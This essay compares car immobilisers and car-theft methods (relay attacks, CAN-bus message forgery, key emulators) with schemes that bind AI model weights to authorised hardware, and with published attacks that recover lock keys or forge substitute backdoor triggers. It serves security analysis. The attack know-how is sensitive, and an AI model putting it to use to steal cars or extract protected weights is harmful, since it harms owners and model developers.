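*Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (Francillon, Danev and Capkun, 2011) showed that a car can easily be made to treat a distant key as if it were nearby. All ten systems tested, from eight manufacturers, were vulnerable. Nine were tested in cars and one, an aftermarket product, only in the laboratory. The attack relayed signals between a device within 30 cm of the car and another near the key, which on some models could be up to eight metres from it. The equipment cost between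 $100 and $1,000. It opened and started cars whose keys were up to 50 metres away and out of sight, and the owner would have noticed nothing. The strength of the cipher made no difference, because the real key supplied the response.

In 2016 the German motoring club ADAC found 24 vehicles from 19 manufacturers vulnerable to a similar attack, according to Slashdot's *Radio Attack Lets Hackers Steal 24 Different Car Models*, which quotes a report in *Wired*.

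A relay attack lets a thief start the car once but does not copy the key. One start is usually enough to steal a car, because the immobiliser does not check again while the engine runs. The thief needs a new key or another attack to restart it later, but has no need to restart a car that will be sold for parts. A single success could also be enough to steal model weights, because an attacker who passed off a genuine machine's attestation as their own would need the key broker to release the decryption key only once.

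As a remedy, Francillon and colleagues proposed distance bounding, in which the car times the key's answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a relay can lengthen the journey but never shorten it. If the exchange takes a time *t* and the key needs a known time *p* to work out its answer, the key can be no further away than

d = c × (t − p) ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond. For a key two metres away the signal's round trip takes about 13 nanoseconds, and for a key 50 metres away about 333. An error of a single microsecond in *t* or *p* corresponds to 150 metres. By comparison, a Hitag2 transponder takes about 12 milliseconds to receive a command and reply, or 36,000 times as long as the 333 nanoseconds. The car therefore needs a very precise clock, and the key has to answer in a time that hardly varies. A better cipher provides neither.

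More simply, owners began to keep their keys in metal boxes, which block the car's signal, and some carmakers supplied keys that stop responding after a few minutes without movement. Such keys are protected when left in the hall overnight, but not when in the pocket of someone walking round a supermarket.

### Forged messages and imitation keys

These measures may have pushed thieves to attack another part of the car. inks' *CAN Injection* (2023) quotes Ken Tindell, an automotive security engineer, who argues that once owners and carmakers had learned to block relays, thieves were unwilling to give up a lucrative trade and found a way round the whole key system. If so, this was displacement again, but to another method instead of another car. Tindell has no figures to support this explanation, but the timing fits.

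The investigation began after thieves stole Ian Tabor's 2021 Toyota RAV4, according to SecurityWeek's *Thieves Use CAN Injection Hack to Steal Cars*. Tabor, another automotive security expert, had twice found the car partly dismantled before the theft. The damage, which had looked like vandalism, came from an attempt to reach the CAN bus, the wiring over which the car's computers exchange messages.

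*The CAN Injection Attack* (Tindell, 2023) reports that the RAV4's key module uses sophisticated cryptography to communicate with the key by radio, but then sends the engine control unit an unprotected message over the internal network to confirm that the key has passed. The thieves' device forges this message, and the engine control unit accepts it. The attack requires physical access to the car's wiring and a ready-made device, which in one case was hidden inside the shell of a portable speaker. It requires no contact with the key, so metal boxes and sleeping keys do not prevent it.

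The three cars that Bokslag examined at least had a protocol to protect this message, whereas the RAV4's manufacturer seems to have put nearly all its effort into the radio link. The RAV4 is the plainest example of the limits of a yes-or-no check. A forged "accepted" message would not decrypt a model's weights, so the forger would have to deceive the key broker.

Thieves can also buy emulators, devices that imitate the key. Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research Welcomes New Offences on Car Theft Tech Devices* (2026) names them alongside signal jammers as equipment that gangs use against keyless cars. The university teams also used imitation keys, to prove that they had recovered the right secrets. A commercial emulator must either obtain the right secret or exploit a car that accepts an answer without it. Sellers have little reason to publish which method their emulators use, so there is much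 less public evidence on emulators than on relays.

It is also hard to say how many thefts involve electronic devices of any sort. London's Metropolitan Police estimate that signal jammers feature in about 60% of the city's car thefts, according to GB News' *Motorists face five years in prison for breaking new driving laws*. A jammer can keep a car from locking or block a tracking device's signal, but it cannot start the engine. The estimate therefore suggests that many of London's car thieves are well equipped, but it does not show how often they defeat immobilisers.

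### How carmakers responded

In 2019, other researchers reported that some Teslas and McLarens still used DST40, more than a decade after Bono and colleagues had broken it. Tesla brought out a new key for the Model S that used DST80, but configured it wrongly. Wouters and colleagues found that an attacker at close range could recover its 80-bit secret in seconds, with only about twice the effort needed for the old key. The problem affected cars made between June 2018 and July 2019. Because the fault lay in the configuration, Tesla could fix it with software, and a few months after the researchers reported it, the company sent out an over-the-air update that let owners correct their own keys.

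Tesla could do this because the fault was in the key's settings. Kia, Hyundai and Toyota had a harder problem, since replacing a weak rule for generating secrets also means changing how dealers and owners add new keys. With hardware binding, some flaws will also be easier to fix than others. Developers can correct a key broker's rules in an afternoon, but a flaw in the processor may remain until the processor is replaced.

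Better ciphers have been available for a long time. Both Verdult papers recommend AES, a public standard that cryptographers have studied for decades, and NXP itself had been encouraging carmakers for years to switch to chips that use it. Verdult and colleagues put the extra cost at a dollar per chip at most and found the industry's reluctance surprising, given that some of the cars cost over $50,000. Van Ours and Vollaard cite a social cost of at least 5,000 euros per theft, so an extra dollar per car would pay for itself if it prevented roughly one theft per 5,000 cars.

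Manufacturers had practical reasons for their reluctance. Bono and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that a stronger cipher needs a larger chip and more power, that new parts have to work with older ones, and that long production cycles can delay a change by years. Texas Instruments said it would keep making the broken transponder for customers who cared more about speed and price, according to eWeek's *RSA Finds More Flaws in RFID* (2005). Another reason is probably that the carmaker pays the extra dollar, while owners and insurers pay for most of the thefts.

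### Laws against theft devices

The UK has legislated against the devices used to steal cars. Owning a relay or jammer had been legal, according to Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last*, so police who found one in someone's bag could do little about it. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), announced two new offences to close this gap, covering the possession, import, manufacture, adaptation and supply of electronic devices for vehicle theft. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to The Open University's *Crime and Policing Act receives royal assent* (2026).

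The ban does not appear to have started, though accounts differ. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), most provisions start only on a day that the government sets by regulation, and section 149, which covers the banned devices, is not among the listed exceptions. In late July 2026 the official version of the Act still marked the companion section 150 as not in force. A law firm's summary, DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, also lists the ban among measures that await further steps. However, Auto Express treats the ban as already in force, as does NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, from a British partnership against vehicle crime.

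Under section 150 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a defendant charged with the possession offence has to produce enough evidence to raise a defence, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. Insurance Edge's description of the offence as putting the burden of proof on the suspect is therefore only partly true. According to NVCRP, legitimate purposes include law enforcement, approved security testing and the development of vehicle systems. Researchers like those who studied Megamos Crypto should therefore be able to keep their equipment if someone has approved the testing.

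Such a ban gives police a chance to act before a theft, because a car thief has to carry the device to the car. It would protect model weights much less, because someone trying to extract a secret from an authorised machine may own the machine and work on it indoors, using laboratory equipment that has many lawful uses.

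## Models altered to work only on chosen hardware

An engine can run without its immobiliser, and thieves exploit this by forging the message that the key has been accepted. Several research groups have tried to avoid this weakness in AI models by building the lock into the weights. These weights give good results only when combined with something the authorised hardware supplies, so a thief who copies the model has no separate check to remove.

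*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tests the widest range of locks. It assumes a thief who has all the model's weights and knows its architecture, but has no authorised hardware. It does not consider attackers with physical access to an authorised machine. The paper says that none of its locks provides security by itself, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get round them. The locks are meant to make a stolen model inconvenient to use, and the paper expects owners to use ordinary encryption as well.

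A model can be tied to authorised hardware with a soft lock or a hard lock. Under either, the locked model must perform almost as well as the original on authorised hardware and take almost the same time to run. On other hardware, a soft lock makes the model perform much worse or take much longer to run, while a hard lock reduces its performance to about the level of random guessing.

### Soft locks

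Soft locks exploit differences between AI chips. Pruning a model, which means setting many of its weights to zero, makes it run faster on some chips but not on others. Chips also differ in the number formats they handle. Converting weights to a coarser format (quantisation) makes a model smaller and faster. Clifford and colleagues retrain a model so that it works in its authorised form and fails in a form that other hardware would need.

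For pruning, the retraining minimises

E(p₁) + λ × (ε − E(p₂))²,

where E(p) is the model's error after pruning a share p of its weights. The first term keeps the error low at the authorised level, p₁. The second pushes the error at the unauthorised level, p₂, towards a target ε, which the researchers set at 5, with λ at 1. On the usual scale, a model that guesses among ten categories has an error of ln 10, or about 2.3, so a target of 5 trains the model to be confidently wrong.

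They tested this on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million weights, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Before pruning, the locked model was 93% accurate, the same as the original. With half its weights pruned, its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, whereas an unlocked copy lost only six percentage points. The lock was weaker for BERT, a language model, on one of three tasks, where light pruning lowered its score by only 15 to 18 points.

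Locking by number format worked when the unauthorised format was coarser. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, was 91% accurate in a 16-bit format but only 10% accurate in 8-bit integers. Locking failed between two 8-bit formats because accuracy in the authorised format dropped to 50% or less, and the unauthorised format was only six or seven points worse.

A thief who has training data can try to undo a soft lock by retraining. Locking the image models took 25 epochs, or passes through the training data. About five epochs of retraining recovered most of the accuracy of models locked against 50% pruning, while models locked against 5% or 25% pruning did not fully recover. But the 5% lock also lowered ResNet-50's authorised accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the three image sets. Another attack, which needs far fewer resources than retraining, restored a good deal of accuracy in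 some set-ups and hardly any in others.

The thief can also leave the lock in place and emulate the authorised chip's arithmetic in software, but this is slower. On OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, it cut the number of tokens processed per second by about 47%. The pruning half of that test zeroed 99.5% of the weights, far more than in any of the accuracy tests, so it is a rough guide at best. Doubling RAND's estimate of a thief's running costs still leaves them below a cent per thousand tokens, which would hardly deter a thief.

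### Hard locks

A hard lock makes the weights unusable without a number, called the fingerprint, that the authorised hardware produces. Software derives the fingerprint by measuring some quirk of the machine. The owner scrambles the weights with the fingerprint as the key and stores only the scrambled version. Each time the model loads, the software measures the machine again and unscrambles the weights in memory. Nobody has to store the key, so a thief cannot find it in a file.

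In the tests, ResNet-18 was 95.4% accurate with the right fingerprint and 10% accurate with any other. How much that protects the model depends on how hard the fingerprint is to guess. Clifford and colleagues propose three kinds, and the simplest counts the clock cycles that a graphics chip takes over a fixed series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, fewer than the 24 unpredictable bits in a Kia key. Testing one guess against weights encrypted with AES took 0.3 seconds of processor time, so testing them all would take

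2²⁰ × 0.3 seconds ≈ 315,000 seconds,

or 3.6 days on one processor.

The researchers make guessing take longer by making wrong guesses harder to recognise. A trained network's weights usually cluster around zero, while wrongly decrypted ones spread evenly over the whole range, so a thief can reject a wrong guess almost immediately. In the improved versions, a wrong guess also produces plausible weights, and the thief has to run the model to find out that they are useless. This raises the total time to between 16 and 33 days for ResNet-18. The advantage should be greater for larger models, because running a large model takes much longer than decrypting it.

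But a thief may not have to guess, because the clock fingerprint was identical on several types of graphics card, including the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000. The researchers see this as an advantage, since an owner can lock a model to a whole family of devices. However, it also means that a thief could run the model on a matching card bought in a shop. A second fingerprint, based on rounding errors, has the same limitation, because cards of the same type running the same software produce the same errors.

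Only the third kind can identify an individual machine. It uses a physical unclonable function, or PUF, a random pattern that manufacturing leaves in a chip, such as the ones and zeros that some memory cells hold when the power comes on. According to earlier measurements that the paper cites, such a pattern in a graphics chip can supply more than 256 bits, too many for anyone to guess. About 5% of the readings may be wrong, so the machine needs error correction to derive the same key every time.

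Hard locks could also shut out the owner. An RTX 4090 gave different clock fingerprints under two versions of its software, so a routine update could make a model unusable. The researchers mention ageing chips and minor hardware revisions as further risks, and suggest letting the lock tolerate small differences.

Unscrambling a small model takes 0.3 to 2.7 seconds at each load and adds no delay afterwards. The time grows in proportion to the number of weights. At the faster rate, a trillion weights would take about eight hours of processor time, though better code and many processors in parallel would shorten the wait.

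A hard lock also has no equivalent of the key broker. The authorised machine supplies the fingerprint to any program that requests it, including one that saves the unscrambled weights to disk. The lock therefore relies heavily on the assumption that the thief never gets access to authorised hardware.

### Three other designs

*Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) encrypts each weight with its own key, which the device calculates from a master key in a security chip. Deep-Lock needs the master key for every query, whereas an immobiliser checks only at the start. *Deep-Lock* argues that a complete decrypted model therefore never sits in memory, although each weight must still be readable when it is used.

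Bang and Lee (2025), in *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption*, encrypt only a few critical layers of a model, usually the last one and a block near it. The decryption key stays in a trusted platform module, a security chip that uses the key without letting anyone export it. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, encryption increased the first load time from 100 to 127 milliseconds and did not slow later queries.

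The third design adapts an attack called a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger in the input makes a model behave differently. *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an image model on correctly labelled pictures that carry a small pattern derived from the authorised hardware's fingerprint. The training data also includes the same kind of pictures without the pattern, labelled wrongly, so the model learns to be accurate only when the pattern is present.

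The table shows what each group reported about a thief who has nothing but the file.

| Design | What the file alone gives | Models tested | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and Mukhopadhyay | Random guessing | 86,166 to 1,250,858 weights | Still random guessing, with 10% of the training data |
| Bang and Lee | No valid answers, but most layers are readable | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights | No test reported |
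| Yang and colleagues | 1% to 15% accuracy | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, on small images | Gain of 0.4 points, with 100 images |

The retraining results are not comparable, because Deep-Lock used 5,000 images, a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set, while Yang and colleagues used 100. The test by Yang and colleagues is therefore little evidence of what a thief with a decent collection of data could do. Deep-Lock's result is stronger, because it shows that a thief with 5,000 images would do better to train a new network from scratch than to start from the scrambled weights.

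The missing test for Bang and Lee's design is a serious gap because a thief would hold most of the weights in readable form. In the Oak Ridge National Laboratory survey *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out that schemes which protect only some layers can fail if the private model derives from a public one, because the attacker already knows a good deal about the hidden part. They recommend choosing which layers to protect based on what is secret and what an attacker already knows. Bang and Lee took their method of choosing layers from research on this problem, but so far they have tried it on only one model.

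Encrypting part of a model is attractive because it takes little computation, and researchers are extending the method to larger models. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts part of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) and keeps the keys in protected hardware. It aims for "practical empirical resistance" and does not formally guarantee that a thief cannot recover the weights.

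### An imitation signal and a certified reply

The Authority Backdoor at first appears to lock a model effectively. On CIFAR-10, the locked ResNet-18 was 94.13% accurate with the hardware pattern, compared with 94.23% for an ordinary model. Without the pattern, its accuracy fell to 6.02%, worse than guessing, because training had rewarded wrong answers when the pattern was absent. Two standard methods for discovering backdoor triggers raised its accuracy to at most 37%.

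Yang and colleagues then attacked their own design with a method adapted to it. The attacker needed the stolen file and correctly labelled images, but no authorised hardware. The attack produced a substitute pattern that restored ResNet-18 to 94.26% accuracy, slightly higher than with the genuine pattern. (The paper's text gives 91.84% for the same test.) The attack did as well on most other models and image sets, but on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest set, it restored ResNet-18 to only 14%, compared with 53% with the genuine pattern.

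The model accepted the substitute even though its pattern differed from the hardware's fingerprint, much as a lock might open for keys of several shapes. An unguessable fingerprint therefore does not protect a model that also accepts other patterns.

In reply, the researchers added randomised smoothing, a technique with a mathematical guarantee. They train the model on images with random noise added. To classify a picture, the model then judges many noisy copies of it and takes the majority answer. If the noise has strength σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, no change to the picture smaller than

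R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.9 and p = 0.99, for example, R is about 2.1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. A substitute pattern that changes the picture by less than R cannot unlock the model for that picture.

The same attack now failed almost everywhere, but authorised users paid heavily for it.

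| ResNet-18 on | Authorised accuracy before | Authorised accuracy after | Without the pattern | With the attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.13% | 78.48% | 14.34% | 14.18% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 98.55% | 62.75% | 14.64% | 14.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.03% | 18.52% | 12.18% | 12.86% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the authorised user's accuracy is only about six points higher than the thief's. Few owners would accept such a loss to protect a model they value for its accuracy.

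The guarantee is also narrower than "certified" suggests, because it rules out only imitation patterns no larger than R. The genuine pattern has to change the model's answers, so it must be larger than R wherever the guarantee holds, and an imitation of the same size could still work. The failure of the attack is good evidence that the scheme resists that attack, but it doesn't prove that others will fail.

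### Recovering a key without reading it

The best-known lock of this type, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), has also been broken the most thoroughly. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) describes training a network with a secret key held by the authorised chip. Each key bit controls a neuron, one of the network's small calculating units. If the bit is 1, the chip reverses the sign of the neuron's result before passing it on. The owner can publish the weights because some of the signs will be wrong without the key. The designers reported that unauthorised use reduced accuracy by 73 to 80 percentage points.

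They also reported that HPNN resisted retraining. According to Alam and Mukhopadhyay, retraining with a tenth of the data brought HPNN models to 82% accuracy on a set of clothing pictures and 79% on CIFAR-10. The two accounts may be compatible, since a thief might do about as well by training a new network on the same data. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe a related lock in *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*. It fixes the outputs of randomly chosen neurons at secret values, and they reported that it also withstood retraining.

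Resistance to retraining is not enough, because an attacker may still be able to recover the key. In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recovered every bit of the HPNN key in all twelve of their tests without reading it from the chip. The attack requires the locked file and a working authorised device that answers queries, but no training data. The researchers used one computer with one graphics card.

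| Network | Length of key | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-layer network | 128 bits | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| ResNet-18 | 196 bits | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 bits | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

A cloud service might notice 100,000 odd queries and block them, but a device in the attacker's own hands would probably answer them all.

A thief hardly needed the key to use the larger networks, which have so much redundancy that reversing a couple of hundred signs barely affects them. With random wrong keys, ResNet-18 was still 94.9% to 95.2% accurate, compared with 95.2% when unlocked, and the vision transformer lost less than one percentage point. The original HPNN tests showed far larger losses, perhaps because many more neurons were locked.

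Clifford and colleagues assume that the thief has no authorised device, so this attack is outside their assumptions. But Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, broke another lock without an authorised device. That lock swaps pairs of columns in a network's weights according to a device's 256-bit PUF key, with a separate key for each of three layers. Its designers put the number of possible keys at 2⁷⁶⁸. In their test, Basak and colleagues used the same key in all three layers for convenience. With the locked weights and 5,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, they recovered about 85% of the key bits in about seven minutes on ten ordinary processors. This raised the network's accuracy from 58% to 93%, close to the original 96%. A new network trained on the same 5,000 images reached only 59%, so in this case the stolen weights gave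 the attacker a large advantage.

A sound cipher produces nonsense if even one bit of the key is wrong, so a key that is 85% correct is useless. With many locks inside models, however, a partly correct key gives a partly working model. Attackers can use the model's accuracy to judge how close the key is, so the large number of possible keys offers little protection.

Oesch and colleagues conclude from the successful attack on HPNN that keeping the key secret is "not sufficient". They distinguish between attackers who copy the locked file, those who recover usable weights, and those who keep querying the device. A lock can stop the first kind of attacker and still fail against the other two.

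### Locks for large models

None of the accuracy tests on locked models described so far used a model with many more than 100 million weights, whereas the largest language models have up to a few trillion. These larger models have even more of the redundancy that made HPNN ineffective on ResNet-18, so locking a few hundred of their neurons at random would do very little. The group that broke HPNN notes in a later paper that removing a quarter of the layers of Llama2-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, reduces its performance only slightly.

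That later paper, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *LLA*, proposes a lock for such models. It targets the few abnormally large values on which language models depend heavily. In Llama-7B, suppressing six of them does more damage than pruning hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. The lock shuffles the values at one point in the model, in an order that the secret key determines. In mathematical terms, the shuffle is a matrix K whose transpose undoes it:

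K × Kᵀ = I.

The owner builds Kᵀ into the published weights, and the authorised chip applies K as it runs the model, so the two cancel. On any other chip, the values arrive in the wrong order. The owner also spreads the influence of the large values over many key bits, to stop an attacker with a partly correct key from recovering most of the model's performance.

A key of 7,168 bits added less than 0.1% to the computation, and the lock withstood a range of attacks by someone able to query an authorised chip. The designers ran these tests themselves, as HPNN's designers did, but they had the experience of breaking HPNN. They assume that the attacker cannot read the key from the chip.

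Their lock needs a small extra circuit in the AI chip, so a developer could not use it on machines already in data centres. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) reviews 37 attempts to obtain a PUF from unmodified hardware by software alone, and still lists as missing any protection that binds a model to one ordinary device. That review covers phones and other small devices, which are in the customer's hands and have little protected memory. In a data centre with recent chips, the model's owner can instead encrypt all the weights and release the key only after attestation.

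## Encrypted weights released only to verified hardware

An owner who encrypts a model's weights still has to decide which machines may have the decryption key, and some service has to enforce that decision whenever a machine starts. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs, published an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It resembles a car immobiliser more closely than the other methods of hardware binding do.

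The WCM standard is for developers whose customers want to run valuable models on their own computers, sometimes to keep everything within one country's borders. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that once the weights reach those computers, the developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it. Most confidential computing for AI protects a customer's data from whoever runs the model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes WCM as the reverse, because it "protects the model from the customer".

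### One release of a key

Before any machine asks for a key, the developer and a custodian (the organisation that runs the key broker) both sign a manifest. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by Siddique, describes its contents. The manifest identifies the weights, lists the fingerprints of the software that may load them, and sets out what evidence the hardware must supply. The broker keeps its own record of which manifest applies, so nobody can present a more permissive one. A release then goes like this:

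1. The serving software, the program that will run the model, starts inside a TEE. It has a temporary pair of transport keys, one public and one private. Only the private key can open what someone has encrypted with the public one.
2. The software asks the key broker for a challenge, which the broker will accept only once.
3. The processor signs an attestation that covers the challenge, the software's fingerprint and the public transport key. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies an attestation too.
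4. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturer, that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them, that the challenge is fresh and that the fingerprint is on the manifest's list.
5. If everything is in order, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the public transport key and sends it. If anything is wrong, it sends no key.
6. The software opens the reply with its private transport key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

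Pattern Labs and Anthropic had described almost the same sequence in their 2025 design, so OPAQUE's contribution is mainly a shared format for the rules and the evidence. A separate broker is necessary because a TEE's memory keys are temporary. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that large services constantly start and stop machines, and something has to keep a long-lived secret that all of them can use.

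The transport key protects against the relay attack that defeats keyless cars. Let *c* be the challenge, *m* the software's fingerprint, *P* the public transport key and *K* the key that decrypts the weights. The hardware signs with its attestation key, *A*, and the two messages are

hardware to broker: Sign_A(*c*, *m*, *P*)

broker to hardware: Encrypt_P(*K*)

An attacker who forwards a genuine machine's evidence to the broker gets back a reply that only that machine can open. If the attacker replaces the transport key in the evidence, the signature no longer matches. A car has no such protection, because the thief needs only the key's answer and not a reply from the car. The protection for weights holds only while the attestation key and the private transport key stay secret.

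### The immobiliser and the manifest compared

The table compares how a car is started with a DST80 key with how a decryption key is released under WCM. Neither design was based on the other, so the comparison is an inference from the two designs.

| Car with a DST80 key | Weight Custody Manifest | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Key with a transponder | Machine with an attestation key | Closely. Each proves that it holds a secret. |
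| The same secret in the key and the car | A secret in the machine only | Partly. The broker checks signatures with public certificates. |
| 40-bit challenge | Single-use challenge | Closely |
| 24-bit signature | Signed attestations | Partly. An attestation also identifies the software. |
| Immobiliser unit | Key broker | Partly. The broker is a separate service whose rules can change. |
| "Accepted" message to the engine control unit | Encrypted decryption key | Poorly. A thief can forge the message but not the key. |
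| Complete, working engine | Encrypted weights | Poorly. The engine needs nothing from the immobiliser except permission. |
| Registering an extra key | Approving another version of the software | Closely |
| No counterpart | Manifest signed by two parties | None |
| No counterpart | Transport key | None |
| No counterpart | Renewal while the model runs | None |
| Ignition lock and metal key | No counterpart | None |

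WCM has the advantage in the second row. Wouters and colleagues extracted the secrets of Kia, Hyundai and Toyota keys from immobiliser units, which was possible because the car has to hold the same secret as the key. A broker holds nothing that would let an attacker imitate an authorised machine, but it does hold the decryption key itself, which is more valuable.

The table leaves out who the attacker is. An immobiliser protects a car's owner from a stranger who has neither the car nor the key. Under WCM, the possible thief may be the customer, who has the authorised machine and as much time with it as they like. DigiCert, a digital certificate issuer, gives the example of a hospital running an outside vendor's AI model, where the vendor wants assurance that the hospital will not extract the model. A closer comparison would be a car rental firm that must give customers the key but prevent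 them from copying it.

WCM requires the serving software to renew its authorisation at set intervals, and to stop work and wipe its decryption key if it fails to. Cars have no equivalent rule because a car that stalls on a motorway may kill someone, whereas an interrupted chatbot answer is a nuisance. UN Regulation 116 forbids most immobilisers from arming while the engine runs. However, the renewal rule could stop every copy of the model that depends on a broker if that broker stays offline for longer than the renewal interval.

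Enforcement also depends on the approved software stopping itself. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's article, the software needs a suitable time source, and a program can record a lapse without actually erasing the key from memory.

### A worthless file and a valuable broker

A thief who copies only the encrypted file gets nothing usable. If the owner used a standard cipher such as AES with a random 256-bit key, the number of possible keys is

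2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷.

A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 4 × 10⁵⁷ years to try every possible key. By comparison, one processor could try every value of Clifford and colleagues' clock fingerprint in a few days. Retraining the encrypted weights wouldn't help a thief either, because they are no better a starting point than random numbers.

The thief can still keep the encrypted file and wait, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". Years later, someone might break into the broker, find a flaw in the cipher or build a quantum computer that can break the key exchange. Corvex's Secure Model Weights uses a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds*. Waiting is less of a threat to weights than to medical records, for example, because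 weights usually lose value as better models appear.

A thief could get the weights faster by attacking the broker than by attacking the chip. Anyone with the broker's permission can decrypt the weights without knowing the key, and anyone who can edit the broker's rules can give themselves that permission. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the administrator's account at the cloud company where the owner keeps both the encrypted weights and the key. The attacker might do this by deceiving an employee, stealing a password or recruiting an insider, and would then get a readable copy of the weights without attacking the hardware. The two companies do not estimate the cost of this attack, but it would probably be far lower than that of a laboratory attack on a chip.

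Cars have a similar weak point in the procedure for adding keys. Dealers must be able to register a new key when an owner loses the old one, and anyone else who gains that ability can register a key of their own.

Where the owner puts the broker determines who has this power. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the following arrangements:

- **The cloud company's own key service.** This is the most convenient, and some of these services can already check attestations. But the cloud company can technically reach the key, and so can anyone who takes over the owner's account.
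- **The owner's own server.** The cloud company no longer has access, but the owner has to build a secure key service, check attestations correctly and connect to the TEE over an outside network.
- **Inside the TEE that runs the model.** The key never leaves protected memory. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the machine may have to stay on indefinitely in order not to lose the key.

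RAND's two highest security levels, meant for models that capable states might try to steal, effectively require the last arrangement. A broker on an ordinary server would not meet them, however carefully it checked attestations.

WCM's two signatures should make it harder for one dishonest employee to loosen the rules unnoticed. They would not stop an administrator who could read the stored key directly or replace the broker's record of which manifest applies.

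Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the broker offline except when a machine needs to load the weights, which gives attackers less time to reach it. Combining this with WCM's renewals would be awkward unless a separate service handled them.

The list of approved software needs as much care as the key. If someone finds a flaw in an approved version, the owner has to remove its fingerprint at once, because an attacker who controls a machine could otherwise run that version and still pass the check. The fingerprint identifies the software but does not measure its quality, so an approved program that can export weights will still be able to do so even if attestation works perfectly. An attacker could also compromise the computers that build the program and tamper with it before anyone takes its fingerprint.

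To guard against tampering, each party can build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of its own software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files.

### What the 91 test cases cover

OPAQUE published WCM as a developer preview, with a software kit and a suite of 91 test cases that anyone can run. Pogorelec reports 32 cases at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. The tests cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the rules that apply while the model runs, and the ancestry of derived models.

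Siddique ran the suite, and all 91 cases passed. He also tried a small example in which the serving software requested a key twice. The broker released a key for the first request, which carried an approved fingerprint. It rejected the second because that request carried an altered program's fingerprint, which was not on the manifest's list.

The example shows that the published code makes the right decision when it receives the right information. It does not involve a TEE or a real model. The broker and the serving software run in one ordinary Python program, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 cases use made-up manufacturer's certificates and do not check a GPU's signature. The Agentic AI Foundation's article describes the suite as a self-test, not independent certification.

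OPAQUE's hardware runs are better evidence. The company says it completed the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Real chips can therefore produce the evidence the broker needs. But the runs didn't include an attacker, so they don't show how well the system would resist an attack. HPNN, one of the locks built into a model's weights, also did well in its designers' tests before Li and colleagues broke it.

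The main weakness, which OPAQUE acknowledges, is that if an attacker has extracted a chip's attestation key, the broker cannot distinguish the attacker's signature from the chip's own. Physical attacks on confidential computing chips are well documented, and OPAQUE refers readers to that research without claiming to have solved the problem.

### Attacks outside the threat model

A threat model states which attackers a design is meant to resist. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a deployment much like the one WCM is for, in which a developer's encrypted model runs on machines that someone else operates. NVIDIA trusts the operator to keep the machines running but not to see the weights or keys. The customer controls its own data but also never sees readable weights. The design should stop an administrator from reading the model's memory, copying readable weights from a disk or attaching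 debugging tools to the running program.

NVIDIA also lists what the design does not protect against:

- physical attack
- side channels, such as power use or timing
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- vulnerable code in the program that runs the model
- a malicious software image from the model's developer
- an application that records users' requests
- an operator who switches the machine off.

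The last three matter mainly to the customer, but any of the first four could expose the developer's weights. The exclusion of physical attack is the most serious for WCM. Guards and cameras make it hard to tamper with a server in a large cloud company's building, but on a customer's own premises the guards work for the customer and may not stop the customer from tampering.

For its second-highest security level, RAND requires the trusted execution environment to resist physical attack, generate and keep the encryption key itself, and run only audited code that cannot output the weights. RAND observed in 2024 that GPUs did not meet the first requirement, citing NVIDIA's H100 documentation.

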